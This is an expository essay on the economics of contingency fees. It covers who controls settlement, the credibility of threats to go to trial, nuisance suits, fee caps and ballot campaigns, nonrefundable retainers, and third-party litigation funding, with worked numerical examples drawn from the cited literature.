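American clients have the legal right to accept or refuse a settlement, but they can hand the decision to their lawyers. They often do, according to studies reviewed in *Contingent Fees, Signaling and Settlement Authority* (Leshem 2009). In *Negotiation, Settlement and the Contingent Fee*, Mnookin (1998) says that the plaintiff's lawyer and the defendant's insurer essentially control settlement in accident cases. Bebchuk and Guzman concede that their effect is likely to be strongest where the client has control, and make no claim about its size.

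In an example from Calandrillo and colleagues, the lowest settlement worth accepting depends on whether the client or the lawyer decides. The plaintiff has a 60 per cent chance of winning $100,000, a trial would cost the lawyer $15,000, and the lawyer's share is one-third. The client expects to keep $40,000 after a trial and so should refuse any settlement below $60,000, which would leave the same amount. The lawyer expects a $20,000 share of the award, or $5,000 after the cost of the trial. A $15,000 settlement would also bring the lawyer $5,000, so the lawyer gains by settling for anything above that. A plaintiff who paid for the trial and kept the whole award would settle for $45,000.

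Calandrillo and colleagues worry mainly about clients whose lawyers settle cheaply, but a client who holds out for $60,000 also takes a risk. The defendant in their example thinks the plaintiff has only a 40 per cent chance of winning and would spend $20,000 on a trial, so will pay at most $60,000 to settle. That leaves no room to negotiate, whereas if the plaintiff paid their lawyer by the hour, the two sides would have a $15,000 range in which to agree.

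Mnookin concludes that fee arrangements in accident cases favour the defence, the reverse of Bebchuk and Guzman's result. A plaintiff's lawyer who receives a third of the settlement would much rather settle for $100,000 after 25 hours than after 150. The defendant's lawyer, who charges by the hour, earns more if the case drags on. Mnookin thinks professional standards and concern for reputation restrain lawyers on both sides to some extent.

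If lawyers routinely settled for too little, we might expect settled cases to bring in less than litigated ones. In *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City*, Helland, Klerman and colleagues (2017) examined the statements that New York lawyers were required to file about their contingency cases from 2004 to 2013. They found almost exactly the same average recovery in settled and litigated cases. This is only weak evidence that lawyers bargain well, because the cases that settle may differ from the rest in size and strength.

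A trial also burdens the client. Calandrillo and colleagues mention travel, childcare, time off work and the distress of reliving an injury. In the running example, the client can expect $6.67, two-thirds of the $10 expected award, and few people would give up a day's pay for that. The client's threat to go to trial is easiest to believe when the possible award is large or the client is angry enough to want a trial anyway.

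Lawyers do not always settle too readily. In *A Note on Settlements under the Contingent Fee Method of Compensating Lawyers*, Polinsky and Rubinfeld (2001) point out that a lawyer who keeps only part of the award will also put less work into a trial. In their example, the award is $15,000 and the lawyer's time is worth $100 an hour. Ten hours of work gives a 30 per cent chance of winning, and 90 hours gives 90 per cent. The defendant knows its defence costs, but the plaintiff's side knows only that there is a 60 per cent chance they are $3,000 and a 40 per cent chance they are $15,000.

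A well-informed client who paid by the hour would buy all 90 hours for $9,000 and could expect an average award of $13,500. This client would demand $16,500, and the defendant would pay it even if the defence were cheap. A lawyer with a 25 per cent share would work only ten hours, for an expected award of $4,500, and a defendant with a cheap defence would then pay no more than $7,500. The lawyer does better by demanding $19,500. Only a defendant with an expensive defence will pay that much, so six cases out of ten go to trial.

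The lawyer's threat in this example is barely credible. The lawyer's share of the expected award is $1,125 for $1,000 of work, a profit of $125, while a client who pays by the hour expects to make $4,500 from a trial. If the lawyer's time were worth $120 an hour, the lawyer would lose money at trial, but a client who paid that rate could still expect to make more than $3,000.

Leshem finds a case in which the client does better by leaving settlement decisions to a lawyer who is reluctant to go to trial. In his model, the plaintiff knows how strong the claim is and the defendant does not, so a high demand might be a bluff. The defendant discourages bluffing by rejecting high demands more often than low ones. A lawyer on contingency has more to lose from a trial than the client does, so a smaller risk of rejection is enough to deter the lawyer from bluffing. More cases settle, and the client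 gains. But Leshem assumes that every plaintiff has a claim worth taking to trial, so his model doesn't cover nuisance suits.

### When a trial raises the lawyer's percentage

Many lawyers take a larger share of the recovery if the case goes to trial. Bebchuk and Guzman cite figures of 25 to 33 per cent for a settlement and 33 to 40 per cent after a trial. Emons and Fluet describe a common scale of one-third for a settlement, 40 per cent after a trial and 50 per cent after an appeal. In New York, by contrast, Helland and colleagues found that lawyers almost always took one-third of the recovery after expenses, the most the law allowed.

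A higher percentage at trial makes the client less eager for a trial. Suppose the lawyer in the $1,000 example takes one-third of a settlement or 40 per cent of a judgment. The client would keep $600 after a trial, and a settlement of $900 leaves the same amount, so the defendant offers $900. If the lawyer takes only 25 per cent of a settlement, the offer falls to $800. Both offers still exceed the $750 that a client paying by the hour would get.

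The effect on the lawyer is the opposite. With a flat one-third share, the lawyer in this example would receive $333 for $250 of trial work, a profit of $83, and would accept a settlement as low as $250. If the share rises to 40 per cent at trial, the profit is $150 and the lawyer would accept no less than $450. Leshem summarises a 2003 article by Choi that uses this effect to explain why clients often let their lawyers decide whether to settle. A defendant who makes a low offer then has to satisfy a lawyer who would be paid more after a trial.

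### The cost has moved to the lawyer

A client on contingency gains from a trial whenever

(1 − *θ*)*pw* > 0,

where *θ* is the lawyer's share. Any chance of winning is enough, apart from the client's own trouble. A lawyer who can quit will go on only if

*θpw* ≥ *a*.

For a plaintiff who pays for the trial and keeps the whole award, the condition was *pw* ≥ *a*. The lawyer's condition is stricter because the lawyer pays the whole cost but gets only part of the award. If the lawyer's share is one-third, the expected award must be at least three times the cost of the trial. The table applies all three conditions to the claims from Rosenberg and Shavell's examples.

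| Claim | Expected award | Cost of trial | Client's gain | Lawyer's gain | Gain if one person paid and kept everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | $10 | $100 | $6.67 | −$96.67 | −$90 |
| Sound but small | $210 | $250 | $140 | −$180 | −$40 |
| Sound and large enough | $700 | $250 | $466.67 | −$16.67 | $450 |

The client would want to take all of these claims to trial, but the lawyer would not take any. For the claim in the running example, the lawyer would do $100 of work for an expected $3.33. The lawyer would need a 30 per cent chance of winning to break even on a trial, compared with 10 per cent for a plaintiff who paid the cost and kept the whole award.

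The last row shows a problem for people with good claims. A trial would net the client and lawyer $450 between them, but a lawyer with a one-third share would rather quit. A 40 per cent share at trial solves this, because the lawyer would then receive $280 for $250 of work. The sliding scale weakens the client's position in Bebchuk and Guzman's model, but without it the lawyer may be unwilling to go to trial.

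Raising the lawyer's percentage would not make the weak claim worth trying, because even a lawyer who took the whole award would be doing $100 of work for $10. The same is true of every negative-expected-value claim whose costs fall due at trial, since no share of an award can be worth more than the whole. A contingency fee therefore cannot make such a claim credible if the lawyer can quit when the trial arrives.

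Polinsky and Rubinfeld's *Aligning the Interests of Lawyers and Clients* (2001) addresses the same mismatch between the lawyer's costs and rewards. It proposes reimbursing part of the lawyer's costs so that the lawyer bears the same share of the costs as of the award. The lawyer's condition for going to trial would then be *θpw* ≥ *θa*, which is the same as *pw* ≥ *a*. A lawyer with a one-third share would expect to make $150 from trying the $700 claim and to lose $30 on the running claim. This would restore the threat behind claims worth trying without creating one for claims that aren't.

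### Can the lawyer be held to it?

The $110 nuisance settlement therefore depends on a lawyer who has to continue at a loss. The same is true in Bebchuk and Guzman's example, where a lawyer who has agreed to a 5 per cent fee would receive $50 for 250 hours at trial. The defendant offers $1,000 because the client can insist on a trial that would cost the lawyer $200.

Even a binding promise to the client may not be enough, because the client and the lawyer can agree to change it. Suppose the fee in that example is one-third. A trial would leave the client with $667 and the lawyer with a profit of $83, or $750 together. If the defendant offers a little more than $750, the lawyer can cut the fee so that both do better than at trial. Bebchuk and Guzman accept that renegotiation would bring the offer back to $750, the same as for a client who pays by the hour.

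In the running example, renegotiation would reduce the settlement to almost nothing. The client expects $6.67 from a trial. If the defendant offers $7 and the lawyer waives the fee, the client is slightly better off than at trial and the lawyer avoids an expected loss of $96.67.

Bebchuk and Guzman answer that lawyers have reputations to protect. A lawyer known for refusing to renegotiate can win better settlements, so clients will value that lawyer more. This is plausible for a lawyer with mostly sound claims, because the occasional trial needed to maintain the reputation may earn money. A lawyer who specialises in weak claims would find the reputation much harder to maintain. Suppose such a lawyer demands $180 from each target and goes to trial whenever a target refuses. Each payment earns the lawyer $35 (a third of $180, less the $25 filing cost), while each refusal costs the lawyer about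 $122 and the client nothing. The lawyer makes money only if fewer than about 22 per cent of targets refuse, whereas a plaintiff who bore all the costs and kept all the payments could break even with 57 per cent refusing.

Chen (2006), in *Nuisance Suits and Contingent Attorney Fees*, concludes that contingency fees encourage nuisance suits. In Chen's model, the fee makes the plaintiff's threat to go to trial credible, which Chen contrasts with earlier economic analyses. The result holds when the client controls the case and the lawyer must see it through. It should not be extended to a lawyer who can drop the case if the target refuses to settle, because that lawyer's threat is weaker than the client's would have been without a contingency fee.

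A defendant who receives a demand from a contingency lawyer needs to know whether that lawyer has taken weak cases to trial. A lawyer who never tries weak cases can still win settlements, for example by suing a defendant who must spend money first.

### Paying the lawyer in advance

A client can also try to make a threat credible by paying for the trial before talks begin. The general reason, given in Rasmusen (1998), is that a plaintiff who has already sunk most of the costs has little more to spend by continuing. In the running example, the client could pay a lawyer $100 in advance. If the target then refused to settle, going to trial would cost nothing more and bring in an expected $10.

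This works only if the client cannot get the money back. If the lawyer would refund the $100 on request, the client would take the refund rather than an expected $10, and the target would know it. The payment has to be a nonrefundable retainer, which *Game Theory and Nonrefundable Retainers* (Brickman and Cunningham, 1997) defines as a fee the client pays in advance and the lawyer may keep without doing any work.

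The economist David Croson and the law professor Robert Mnookin defended such retainers in 1996, complaining that critics had overlooked the strategic benefits in bargaining. Brickman and Cunningham, who had been attacking the retainers for nearly a decade, replied that the retainers were unethical and unenforceable, and that many courts had come to agree.

The strategic argument is right but incomplete, because the commitment is expensive. With a nonrefundable retainer, the plaintiff pays for the trial when making the threat. In the running example, the plaintiff has to spend $125 before the target responds, instead of $25. If the two sides then split the savings from settling, the target pays $110 and the plaintiff is $15 worse off than if there had been no suit. A plaintiff who can get the full $180 makes $55. Under a contingency fee, the client risks none of this money.

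The main legal objection to nonrefundable retainers is that they impair a client's right to dismiss a lawyer, because a client who has paid in advance would lose the money. Brickman and Cunningham made this argument in *Nonrefundable Retainers* (1993), and New York's highest court accepted it in *Cooperman*. According to New York Legal Ethics' *Non-Refundable Fees*, the court held that a lawyer must be ready to refund fees paid in advance for future work. A lower court in the same case had called it "unconscionable" for a lawyer to claim to have earned such large sums just by filing a notice of appearance.

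Other courts have taken a similar view of advance fees. A columnist in *Washington Lawyer* (2019), the D.C. Bar's magazine, advised lawyers never to use the term "non-refundable" in a fee agreement. He or she quoted a Colorado ruling that it makes no sense to call a fee earned on receipt if the client can recover the unearned part.

The courts object to the retainer, and Croson and Mnookin defend it, because the client cannot recover the money. This makes the client less free to dismiss the lawyer and also less likely to drop the case. Where the law guarantees a refund, a target can expect the client to ask for the $100 back as soon as talks fail. The New York court left room for a general retainer, which secures a lawyer's availability without paying for any particular work. That is little help to a plaintiff with a weak claim, who still has to pay the $100 for the trial.

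## Whether contingency lawyers turn weak claims away

A lawyer on a one-third contingency fee who tried the $1,000 claim in the running example would do $100 of work for an expected $3.33, and so has good reason to refuse the client at the first meeting. A lawyer who charges by the hour has no such reason, because the client pays the $100 whether the claim succeeds or fails. On this argument, contingency fees should reduce the number of weak claims, although critics often blame them for frivolous lawsuits. The economist Alexander Tabarrok drew that conclusion in Marginal Revolution's *Give the Lawyer his Cut* (2005), where he described contingency lawyers as screeners who spare the courts from examining bad cases.

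### Why the two sides pay their lawyers differently

James Dana and Kathryn Spier formalized the argument in 1993. A lawyer can judge what a claim is worth and an injured client usually can't, so the client relies on the lawyer's advice about whether to sue. A lawyer paid by the hour profits by advising the client to sue. A lawyer who takes a share of the award profits only if the expected share exceeds the cost of the work, and so drops the weaker claims. *Why Plaintiffs' Attorneys Use Contingent and Defense Attorneys Fixed Fee Contracts* (Emons and Fluet, 2013) also considers the defendant's lawyer.

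Converted to dollars, their numerical example has judgments spread evenly between $0 and $60,000, and each case costs the lawyer on either side $10,000. A plaintiff with a lawyer wins two-thirds of the time against a defendant without one, and one-third of the time if both have lawyers. Hiring a lawyer therefore saves the defendant a third of the judgment on average, which covers the $10,000 only when at least $30,000 is at stake.

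If defendants fight only those cases, smaller claims go unopposed, and the plaintiffs' lawyer profits from taking any claim for $15,000 or more. If defendants fight every case, the lawyer takes only claims for $30,000 or more. Defendants prefer the second outcome, but a defendant who knew the figures would not spend $10,000 to save $5,000 on a $15,000 claim, so the threat to fight is not credible.

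A fixed fee makes the defendant's threat to fight every claim believable. The defendant doesn't know how much is at stake and leaves the decision to a defence lawyer, who charges $12,500 for any case and so recommends fighting all of them. The plaintiffs' lawyer foresees this and brings only the large claims. The average judgment at stake is then $45,000, and fighting saves the defendant $15,000, which is more than the $12,500 fee. The target of the lawsuit is using a method Schelling described for the threatener, who could hand the matter to an agent paid to carry out the threat.

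Most real defence lawyers charge by the hour, but they too profit from every case they fight. It is harder to accept that the defendant doesn't know what a claim is worth. An insurer that handles thousands of accident claims knows roughly the value of each, and has little reason to let its lawyer decide whether to fight.

The claims that lawyers turn away in this example are small, not false. A lawyer who looks only at the expected fee treats a small claim and a doubtful one the same way.

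### Claims that pay without a trial

Nobody settles in Emons and Fluet's example, but a lawyer who expects to settle does not need a claim to be profitable at trial. Suppose a lawyer files 100 claims like the one in the running example, demands $180 for each and drops any that the target refuses to pay. Filing all 100 costs $2,500. If 60 targets pay, the lawyer's one-third share is $3,600, for a profit of $1,100, although the lawyer would lose money by taking any of the claims to trial. The lawyer profits as long as fewer than about 58 per cent of targets refuse.

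The lawyer is still choosier than a plaintiff who acts alone. In Rosenberg and Shavell's model, a plaintiff who keeps the whole settlement files whenever *f* < min(*b*, *w*). A lawyer who pays the filing cost and receives only a share files when

*f* < *θ* × min(*b*, *w*).

A lawyer who receives one-third of a $200 settlement would spend at most about $67 on filing. A nuisance claim that cost $100 to file would therefore be worthwhile for a plaintiff acting alone but not for a contingency lawyer. But neither calculation includes the chance of winning. Lawyers screen for claims that settle for much more than they cost to bring. How closely that screening tracks merit depends on how carefully defendants examine claims before paying.

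Calandrillo and colleagues argue that contingency lawyers seek the highest return per hour, so several small settlements can be worth as much to them as one excellent case that goes to trial. Such a lawyer may turn down a strong claim that needs a year of work and accept a weak one that needs only a letter.

Engstrom and Holland-Stergar cite a 2025 study in which lawyers turned away 53 per cent of the injured people who contacted them, up from 22 per cent in the late 1980s. They also cite Herbert Kritzer, a leading defender of the contingency system, who found that contingency lawyers reject baseless claims. But the 53 per cent must also include people whose injuries were real but whose claims were too small or too hard to prove.

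### What happens when the law limits the fee

Tabarrok and Eric Helland tested the screening argument in *Contingency Fees, Settlement Delay, and Low-Quality Litigation* (2003). If contingency lawyers screen and hourly lawyers don't, claims should be weaker where lawyers have more reason to charge by the hour. One test compared states in 1992 using difference-in-differences, a method that compares gaps between groups rather than raw levels, so that a general tendency to sue more in one place does not distort the result. The other followed medical malpractice claims in Florida before and after a law limited contingency fees.

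Helland and Tabarrok concluded that hourly fees encourage low-quality suits and delay settlement, while contingency fees do the reverse. The finding on delay fits the incentives, since an hourly lawyer earns more from a longer case.

Helland and Tabarrok's critics doubted that limits on contingency fees lead lawyers to bill by the hour. Tabarrok (2005), in *More on Contingent Fees*, thought it obvious that lawyers who can't charge one way will charge another, and compared a limit on contingency fees to a ban on tips for waiters. Giacalone (2005), in *trivializing economics (Tabarrok and Helland)*, disagreed, and named Walter Olson and Lester Brickman as fellow critics of the pair's later book on the subject. The doubt is reasonable, because many injured people can't pay by the hour, and a limit may leave them with no lawyer. But if the limit had only made contingency lawyers choosier, the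 remaining claims should have been stronger, and Helland and Tabarrok's result suggests they were weaker.

A more serious difficulty is that screening should work best in malpractice cases, because the lawyer has to pay medical experts and may well get nothing. Kritzer reported that 42.9 per cent of malpractice cases brought the lawyer no fee, compared with 3 per cent of car accident cases. Helland and Tabarrok's Florida result is good evidence about claims that are expensive to bring, but it is little evidence about what lawyers do when a demand costs only $25 to make.

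### What New York's records can reveal

Helland and colleagues examined closing statements for 292,689 contingency claims in Manhattan and the Bronx from 2004 to 2013, including claims that brought in no money.

| | Number of claims | Settled | Abandoned | Decided by a court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lawsuit filed | 132,431 | 76% | 22% | 0% |
| Lawsuit filed | 160,258 | 91% | 6% | 2% |
| All claims | 292,689 | 84% | 13% | 1% |

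(The outcome of the remaining 1 or 2 per cent is unclear.)

A high settlement rate could mean that lawyers accept only sound claims and defendants recognise them as sound, or that defendants routinely pay to be rid of worthless ones. Abandoned claims are just as ambiguous. A lawyer may drop a claim because the medical records turn out badly, which is a late form of screening, or because the defendant refused to pay and the lawyer never meant to go further. Plaintiffs abandoned only 6 per cent of the suits they filed, so either few of them were bluffing or few defendants refused to pay the ones who were.

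The median settlement was $12,000, and a tenth of settlements were for $1,534 or less. In a random sample of 100 statements, the median expenses were 3 per cent of the recovery. With the usual one-third fee, the lawyer earned a little under $4,000 from a median settlement and at most about $500 from one in the smallest tenth. When lawyers hired experts, the experts alone cost an average of $3,654, so a lawyer would have lost money by preparing many of the smallest claims for trial. Some of the smallest settlements may have been nuisance payments, but a valid claim for a minor injury, such as a sprained wrist, can also settle for $1,500.

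Separating the two would require an independent measure of merit, which the forms don't contain. They also omit people whom lawyers turned away and plaintiffs who paid by the hour, so no one can measure screening from these records alone.

### One price for nearly every claim

Engstrom and Holland-Stergar find little sign that lawyers charge a larger share for risky claims and a smaller share for safe ones, as they might in an ordinary market. In 2024 they searched the websites of 500 injury firms, ten from each state, for a fee percentage. Only 22 firms gave one. Of these, 21 charged about a third, and the other was a workers' compensation firm whose fees a judge sets. Only one of the 500 firms advertised that it charged less than its competitors.

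Clients can't see what different lawyers charge, so they can't shop around. They also tend not to notice the fee much, because it comes out of money they have never held, at an uncertain date. Firms compete for clients by advertising instead, and 19 of the 25 most expensive Google search terms in the United States concern injury claims. This undermines Bebchuk and Guzman's assumption that competition holds the fee down to the cost of the expected work. Even so, Engstrom and Holland-Stergar agree with Kritzer that injury lawyers earn, on average, little more than lawyers who charge by the hour.

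Charging every client a standard percentage leads lawyers to reject more claims than they need to. People with sound but difficult claims find no lawyer, although one might have taken the case for a larger share. Clients with safe claims also pay for a risk that the lawyer doesn't bear.

### The case for a cap

Lester Brickman, who has criticised contingency fees for decades, tells the story of Mary Corcoran in *Lawyer Barons*. Her husband died when a freight train hit him, and the railway offered her $1.4 million. A lawyer she met in a bar then arranged for a leading Chicago firm to represent her for 25 per cent of whatever she recovered. After two years the firm had been unable to improve on the offer, so it advised her to accept it and waived its fee. The lawyer who had referred her still demanded his 40 per cent share of the waived fee, or $140,000, and the Illinois courts upheld the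 demand.

Brickman's general complaint is that lawyers select their cases carefully, win most of them and then charge as if each had been a gamble. In a 1994 publication of the Manhattan Institute, which campaigns for changes to the tort system, he and two co-authors estimated that such fees often worked out at $1,000 to $5,000 an hour. He accepts that most injured people could not sue without a contingency fee. If he is right that lawyers select cases carefully, that is evidence that they screen out weak claims.

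Kritzer's figures suggest that each man is right about a different kind of case. Lawyers take little risk on car accident cases, where they go unpaid 3 per cent of the time, but a considerable risk on malpractice cases, where they go unpaid 43 per cent of the time. Thirteen states nevertheless cap fees specifically in malpractice cases, where Engstrom and Holland-Stergar say caps make the least sense.

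Corcoran needed a rule that let lawyers charge only for what they added to an existing offer. A percentage cap would not have helped her, because she had agreed to 25 per cent, the limit that Uber later proposed for California. New York's experience is better evidence for caps. In 1955 a retired judge found that 60 per cent of the contingency agreements on file there gave the lawyer half of the recovery. In 1957 the courts in Manhattan and the Bronx limited fees to one-third or a sliding scale. Half a century later, Helland and colleagues found lawyers charging a third and still handling almost 30,000 claims a year. Clients kept more of their money, though nobody recorded how many people the limit left without a lawyer.

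### What a cap does to sound and weak claims

A lower percentage raises the smallest award that a lawyer will go to trial for. It also reduces the lawyer's profit from a nuisance settlement, but may not eliminate that profit. The table applies three percentages to a trial that costs the lawyer $250, as in the earlier examples of sound claims, and to the $180 nuisance demand, which costs $25 to file.

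| Lawyer's share | Smallest expected award worth a $250 trial | Lawyer's profit when a target pays $180 | Refusals at which the lawyer breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | $750 | $35 | 58% |
| 25% | $1,000 | $20 | 44% |
| 20% | $1,250 | $11 | 31% |

If fees were capped at 20 per cent, the lawyer would refuse to try a claim with a 90 per cent chance of winning $1,300, but the nuisance demand would still be profitable if seven in ten targets gave in. A cap discourages lawyers most from taking claims that need a lot of work, and a nuisance claim needs very little.

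Engstrom and Holland-Stergar argue on similar grounds that fee caps leave people with sound claims without a lawyer, and that a lawyer on a smaller share will put less work into the remaining claims. Their strongest evidence is a 2009 survey in which the research institute RAND asked nearly 1,000 injury lawyers about hypothetical malpractice cases. The lawyers were less willing to take a case under a fee limit. In an earlier study, RAND found that California's sliding scale for malpractice cases had cut lawyers' fees by 46 per cent, and inferred that lawyers would become more selective.

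Engstrom and Holland-Stergar are more confident in their conclusion than this evidence warrants, since lawyers have an interest in saying that caps will make them refuse clients. Patricia Danzon's 1986 study of actual malpractice claims found that fee limits had no systematic effect on their number. They reply that Danzon treated all caps alike, including ones too high to matter (Oklahoma's is 50 per cent). The criticism is fair, but the effect of a strict cap on actual claims remains unmeasured. The arithmetic does support their conclusion, and a 20 per cent cap would be much stricter than the one New York's lawyers have worked under.

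Engstrom and Holland-Stergar would rather have states publish data from closing statements like New York's, so that clients could compare lawyers by fee, speed and results. This might lower fees for safe claims without limiting what lawyers can charge for risky ones.

### The recent campaigns

Campaigns for strict caps on contingency fees in Colorado, Nevada and California have all ended without a cap. In Colorado, the sponsors of a 25 per cent limit withdrew it in 2024, before it reached the ballot.

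In Nevada, Uber backed an initiative to cap lawyers' contingency fees at 20 per cent in all civil cases. The company was facing more than 1,000 suits from passengers who alleged sexual assault. The state's Supreme Court blocked the initiative in January 2025 because its description for voters was misleading. According to *Uber's Ballot Initiative*, by the law firm DK Law, Uber then made a deal in the legislature that lowered its required insurance from $1.5 million to $1 million, and the two sides agreed to a six-year truce.

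Uber tried again in California in October 2025 with a measure that would have guaranteed car accident victims at least 75 per cent of their recovery. The official estimate was that the trial courts would probably save millions to tens of millions of dollars a year, depending partly on how many fewer cases people filed (California Secretary of State, 2026). The state's health programme for people on low incomes could lose a similar amount, partly because it recovers some of its costs from accident compensation.

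The measure had qualified for the November 2026 ballot, as had a rival measure from the state's trial lawyers that would have increased Uber's liability for sexual misconduct. Each side had raised or set aside more than $75 million, according to CalMatters' *Newsom signs law that lets Uber, attorneys avoid ballot measure fight* (2026). Both sides withdrew their measures in June 2026, and the governor signed a compromise, Senate Bill 623, which does not change lawyers' fees.

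The new law limits what victims of ride-hailing crashes can recover for treatment by doctors who wait for payment until the case ends. Advocate (2026), a magazine for plaintiffs' lawyers, reports that the limit is the 70th percentile of what local providers bill for comparable care. Smaller recoveries mean smaller fees, so lawyers may become choosier about which of these cases they take, even without a cap on fees.

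## Outside funding of lawsuits

A doctor who treats a crash victim and waits for payment until the case ends is in effect lending money against the claim. Specialist companies also provide cash against claims. Some advance living expenses to injured people, some pay the legal bills of businesses with large claims, and others finance whole law firms. The money helps people bring sound claims they could not otherwise afford, though business groups say it also pays for frivolous ones.

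### How the money moves

A consumer advance goes to an injured person who already has a lawyer on contingency and needs money to live on. Avraham and Wickelgren, in *Third-Party Litigation Funding*, put the average advance at $1,750 to $4,500 and the usual interest at 2 to 5 per cent a month, which compounds to between 27 and 80 per cent a year. When the claim settles or wins, the lawyer takes the fee first, then the funder takes its share, and the plaintiff keeps the rest. The advance is non-recourse, so the funder bears any shortfall and gets nothing if the claim fails. The plaintiff still decides whether to settle.

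Elwin Francis borrowed $27,000 in this way and settled his injury claim several years later for $150,000. His lawyers took about $51,500 in fees and expenses, two funders took about $98,400, and Francis received $111.

In single-case commercial funding, a business with a large claim, often over a contract, a patent or a breach of competition law, finds a funder to pay its lawyers as the case proceeds. If the business wins, the funder takes a share of the proceeds or a multiple of what it spent, and contracts commonly repay the funder's outlay before the client receives anything. If the business loses, the funder loses its money and, under the English rule, may also have to pay the winner's costs. The average deal of this kind in 2024 was worth $6.6 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Litigation Finance’s New Money Fades in ‘Tight’ Capital Market*. The client formally decides whether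 to settle, but a funder that pays in stages has some influence.

Law firms can take an ordinary loan or sell an interest in a group of cases. Landeo and Nikitin (2016), in *Financially-Constrained Lawyers*, report that specialist lenders charge firms 15 to 20 per cent a year and take the firm's future fees as security. The firm has to repay such a loan even if it loses every case. A portfolio funder without a guarantee of repayment collects from the whole group's fees, so it loses little from one defeat if the other cases succeed.

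| | Consumer advance | Single-case commercial funding | Law-firm funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the money | The plaintiff, for living costs | The plaintiff's lawyers and experts | The firm |
| Who decides whether to settle | The plaintiff | The plaintiff, sometimes under the funder's influence | Each client, usually on the firm's advice |
| Who gets paid first | The lawyer, then the funder, then the plaintiff | The contract decides, and often puts the funder first | The firm takes its fee and repays the funder from it |
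| Who loses if a claim fails | The funder | The funder | The firm, on an ordinary loan; a portfolio funder can still collect from other cases |

### What a funder adds to a contingency fee

A contingency lawyer already pays for the litigation, but American ethics rules generally stop lawyers from paying a client's rent. An injured person who can't work may therefore have to accept a low settlement offer. Avraham and Wickelgren compare the defendant to the only buyer in a market and a funder to a second buyer, whose money gives the plaintiff time to hold out for a better settlement. The counter-offer argument against Bebchuk's staged threat relied on the defendant being able to wait indefinitely at no cost, and a funder's advance lets the plaintiff wait too.

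Funders also have more money than most law firms and can spread their risk over more cases. Taking a medical malpractice claim to trial costs an average of $97,000, according to figures that Landeo and Nikitin cite. A small firm could go bankrupt after losing two or three such cases in a row, while a funder with a hundred cases can treat each loss as a normal expense.

Outside funding can also increase nuisance settlements. In Rosenberg and Shavell's game, the defendant in the running example will settle for up to $200, the cost of a defence. If a funder paid for an extra $50 of work on the complaint, and that work added $200 to the cost of the defence, the plaintiff could demand up to $400.

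But a funder with purely financial aims has no more reason than a contingency lawyer to take the $1,000 claim to trial. The funder would lose money if it committed itself by paying for the trial in advance, just as a client would by paying a nonrefundable retainer.

Steinitz (2011), in *Whose Claim Is This Anyway?*, argues that funding joins a plaintiff who will sue once in a lifetime to an investor who uses the courts constantly. Unlike a plaintiff with only one claim, a funder with many can gain by taking some to trial at a loss if this persuades later targets to settle. Suppose a funder backs 100 claims like the one in the running example, and the first ten targets refuse to pay. The funder loses $115 on each by going to trial. If this convinces the other 90 to pay $180 each, the funder and its clients make a net gain of $13,950 from them, far more than the $1,150 lost on the trials.

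A funder can build a reputation for going to trial only if targets know which claims it funds. A law requiring funders to identify themselves might therefore make some threats more credible, although it would also let targets find out which funders never go to trial.

Some funders also want more than money. Steinitz's examples include Paula Jones's harassment suit against President Clinton, brought with help from one of his political opponents, and a hypothetical foreign state fund that uses a lawsuit to obtain an American company's military technology. In the running example, a trial would cost the target $210 on average and the threatening side $90. A business rival who gained 43 cents from every dollar the target lost would break even by paying for that trial. Such a funder's threat is credible even though the claim is almost worthless, and the funder would reject any settlement below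 its gain from the trial.

### Do loans make plaintiffs refuse to settle?

Critics of consumer advances argue that a plaintiff in debt will reject reasonable offers, because most of a settlement would go to the funder and losing at trial would cancel the debt. Daughety and Reinganum tested this argument in *The Effect of Third-Party Funding of Plaintiffs on Settlement*, using a model where only the plaintiff knows how large the award would be.

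Suppose awards are spread evenly between $40,000 and $60,000 and every plaintiff has an 80 per cent chance of winning. The lawyer takes a third, and a trial would cost the defendant $10,000. Without a loan, each plaintiff demands the expected award plus the defendant's trial cost, which comes to between $42,000 and $58,000. As in Leshem's model, the defendant discourages exaggeration by rejecting high demands more often than low ones. Half of the cases then go to trial.

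Suppose the plaintiff owes a funder $6,000, roughly what a $3,000 advance becomes after two years at 3 per cent a month. The plaintiff must repay all of it from a settlement but will repay it only 80 per cent of the time after a trial, so going to trial saves an average of $1,200. Rejection is therefore a weaker punishment for exaggerating, and the defendant has to reject high demands more often to deter it equally well. Larger debts make this worse until they are large enough to take everything the plaintiff recovers.

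| Repayment due if the plaintiff recovers enough | Cases that go to trial |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| $6,000 | 56% |
| $20,000 | 75% |
| $40,000 or more | 0% |

At $40,000, the funder takes everything the lawyer leaves, even from the largest award. A plaintiff with a $60,000 injury then has no more reason to risk a trial than one with a $40,000 injury. All plaintiffs demand $50,000, the average cost of a trial to the defendant, and the defendant pays. The plaintiff's only gain is the advance. Avoiding trials leaves the plaintiff and the funder about $3,300 more per case to share, so in theory they would choose this contract.

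Daughety and Reinganum stress that the plaintiff must keep control of the case. A funder that could decide whether to settle would hold out for more when the injury was serious, and cases would again go to trial.

This result changes when the defendant has the private information. If the award is known to be $50,000 and only the defendant knows the chance of losing, which could be anything from zero to 100 per cent, the plaintiff does best by demanding $50,000. Defendants with at least an 80 per cent chance of losing pay, and the other four-fifths go to trial. A loan that led the plaintiff to demand more would reduce the combined expected return of the plaintiff and funder, so they choose a contract that does not change the demand, and the settlement rate stays the same.

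The result that every case settles depends on much larger loans than most plaintiffs receive. According to Avraham and Wickelgren, funders generally limit an advance to $20,000 or 10 per cent of the expected recovery. In Daughety and Reinganum's model, modest debts lead to more trials. They conclude that if loans cause trials, the repayments must be too small rather than too large, so a cap on interest could lead to more trials. That follows from the model, but the model leaves out that a plaintiff who had already sold the whole recovery would have little reason to attend medical examinations or testify well.

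Spier and Prescott (2019), in *Contracting on Litigation*, find that outside funding reduces settlement. In their model, the two sides dislike risk and openly disagree about what a court will award. For example, the plaintiff might expect an average award of $120,000 and the defendant $80,000. Each would pay $15,000 to avoid the uncertainty of a trial, and each would spend $5,500 on the trial itself. Without outside funding, the plaintiff would accept as little as $99,500 and the defendant would pay up to $100,500, so they settle.

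A funder that expects an average award of $100,000 now offers the plaintiff $33,333 for a third of it. The plaintiff thinks that third is worth $40,000 but is willing to sell because selling removes more than half of the burden of risk. A trial is then worth about $101,200 to the plaintiff, which is the funder's cash plus the remaining two-thirds of the award, minus the costs and the smaller burden of risk. The defendant won't pay that much, so the case goes to trial.

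Litigants can also share risk with each other. In one malpractice case that Spier and Prescott describe, the two sides agreed before trial on limits to the payout, which cut a $30 million jury award to $5.3 million. Such agreements also make trials more attractive, but they find that contracts with outsiders reduce settlement further.

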